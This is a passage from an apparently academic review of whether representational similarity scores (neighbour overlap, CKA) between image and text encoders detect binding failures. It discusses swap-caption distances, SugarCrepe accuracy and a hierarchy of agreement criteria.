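Gideoni and colleagues report contrary evidence. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA, a system that connects an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. The image encoders had the same kind of architecture but different training objectives. Versions whose image encoder had higher neighbour overlap with the language model tended to do better on Winoground and on three other tests where such systems often fail. One of these asks the system to count the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation was close to zero, so overlap was not just a sign of a better encoder.

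One reason may be that the connection between an image encoder and a language model is easier to learn when they organise concepts alike. In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues removed certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the data used to connect an image encoder to LLaVA's language model. Both had already learned these concepts separately. The combined system named them in 21.5% of the relevant images, compared with 87.3% when the data included them.

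The result for the 37 systems challenges the claim that similarity scores miss these failures altogether. But the correlation shows only that systems with higher overlap tend to fail less, and a system with high overlap could still be unable to bind. Winoground also tests several skills besides binding, and the researchers did not raise the overlap of any one system to see whether it failed less.

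Outside vision, no study seems to have measured both similarity and one of these failures in models with different objectives. The evidence that masked models store the two directions of a fact separately came from comparing states within a single model. For probability sensitivity, even a comparison of behaviour across objectives is missing.

### Measuring the distance to a swap caption

A more targeted approach is to measure the distinction directly. Lo did this for the text encoders of 18 image-text models, using captions such as "a red car and a blue dog". All the combinations of two objects out of ten and two colours out of six gave 675 captions, each with its swap. The measurement is simply the distance between the two vectors:

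$$d=\lVert \mathbf{t}-\mathbf{t}'\rVert$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is the vector for the true caption and $\mathbf{t}'$ the vector for its swap. Image vectors have length 1, so no image can score the two captions more than $d$ apart. If $d$ is zero, the model can't reject the swap, however good its image encoder is.

The average distance ranged from 0.195 for ALIGN to 0.321 for a large SigLIP model, or cosines of about 0.98 and 0.95, respectively. It was 0.237 for the CLIP model from which NegCLIP was made and 0.320 for NegCLIP.

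A caption and its swap could be much farther apart and still be similar to other descriptions of the same objects and colours. Lo compared each pair with a neutral caption such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If both captions have a cosine of at least $1-\delta$ with the neutral one, each is within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of it, so they can be at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. In the 18 models, the distances were only 25% to 35% of that limit.

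Lo then measured 14 of the models on 4,757 SugarCrepe items. The table shows accuracy and the distance between the true and false captions, both averaged over all the models.

| What the false caption does | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps two objects | 0.266 | 64.9% |
| Swaps two attributes | 0.305 | 68.4% |
| Replaces a relation | 0.339 | 70.1% |
| Replaces an attribute | 0.410 | 82.8% |
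| Replaces an object | 0.490 | 92.9% |

The correlation between distance and accuracy is 0.99, but it is based on only five categories, which also differ in other ways. The results for single items are better evidence. When Lo sorted each model's items by distance, accuracy rose steadily from 58% for the tenth of items with the closest captions to 93% for the tenth with the most distant ones.

The distance between captions predicts which captions are difficult, but not which models are accurate. Across the 14 models, the correlation between a model's average distance and its accuracy was 0.07 on all the items and −0.15 on the swaps. Some models place all captions further apart, and dividing the distance by the limit to correct for this raised the correlation on the swaps to 0.59. A large distance is necessary for choosing the right caption but not sufficient, because the image vector must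 also be more similar to the right caption than to the wrong one.

### Finer scores and better test inputs

A defender of similarity scores could reply that the problem is how people use them. A stricter score, or test inputs chosen to vary the pairing, might detect what the usual comparisons miss.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues set out an ordering of the ways in which two models can agree about a set of inputs. The main ones, from weakest to strongest, are:

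1. Each input has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both models.
2. Each input ranks all the other inputs in the same order of distance.
3. All the distances between inputs, taken together, are in the same order.
4. All the distances are in the same proportions.
5. All the distances are equal.

Two models that agree exactly at one level also agree at all the weaker ones, but they can agree at a weak level and not at a stronger one. Neighbour overlap tests the weakest level on the list, while linear CKA depends on the ratios between distances. Shi and colleagues use this to explain why studies of the same models have reached opposite conclusions about convergence.

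The objective can affect which levels two models reach. In a simplified mathematical setting, Shi and colleagues prove that, given enough data, two learners with different contrastive losses come to agree on the order of all the distances but not on the distances themselves. Experiments on trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

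A strict enough criterion would detect the extra pairing feature in the first example, because that feature changes some distances. In practice, every criterion needs some tolerance, since even two copies of the same model trained from different starting points won't match exactly. The pairing feature is detectable only if its effect is larger than these ordinary differences. Even perfect agreement at the top level would not reveal the failure with the rotated captions, because all the levels depend only on the inner products within each encoder, and a rotation leaves those unchanged.

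Weng and colleagues tested how much a finer scale helps by restricting CKA to near neighbours and repeating the experiment in which every image received a similar image's caption. CKA kept 92% of its advantage over random captions when computed over all pairs of items, and 40% when computed over nearest neighbours only. The finer scale was a clear improvement, but at every scale the similar captions still scored higher than the set in which 80% of the captions were the originals.

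In principle, better test inputs can make a similarity score much more sensitive to a difference between models. In the first example, suppose the test images are so alike in other respects that each of the ten shared features has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1. The pairing feature still has a variance of 0.1, and linear CKA falls from 0.9995 to 0.30.

Some evidence suggests that scores respond to the structure of captions. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) found that linear CKA between language and vision models fell when they scrambled the captions' words or kept only the nouns. But scrambling makes a caption ungrammatical, and a language model may represent ungrammatical text differently for reasons unrelated to which word goes with which object. A swap caption would be a stricter test because it is normal English.

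Weng and colleagues' results suggest that the change in a similarity score can be more useful than the score itself. For each of 36 combinations of separately trained image and text encoders, they trained a small network to connect the encoders. Neighbour overlap before this training hardly predicted how well the combinations would match images with captions afterwards (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.13). The share of that overlap lost when similar captions replaced the originals predicted it much better (0.65 to 0.69).

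The same method could test for binding, using a set of scenes that includes each scene's swap. Researchers would exchange the captions within each pair and measure how far the similarity between images and captions falls. If a text encoder gives a caption and its swap the same vector, the score won't change. A fall would show that both encoders represent the pairing and agree about it to some extent, although the model's cosine might still not depend on it.

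Pham and colleagues retrained two copies of SigLIP that differ only in their loss. These copies would suit the direct test proposed earlier for the fourth premise, which compares models on both ordinary photographs and swapped scenes. A third copy, retrained with the standard loss but with the data in a different random order, would show how much similarity varies by chance. If the copies with different losses scored as similar on swapped scenes as the two with the same loss, that would be much stronger evidence that the scores themselves miss what the loss changed.
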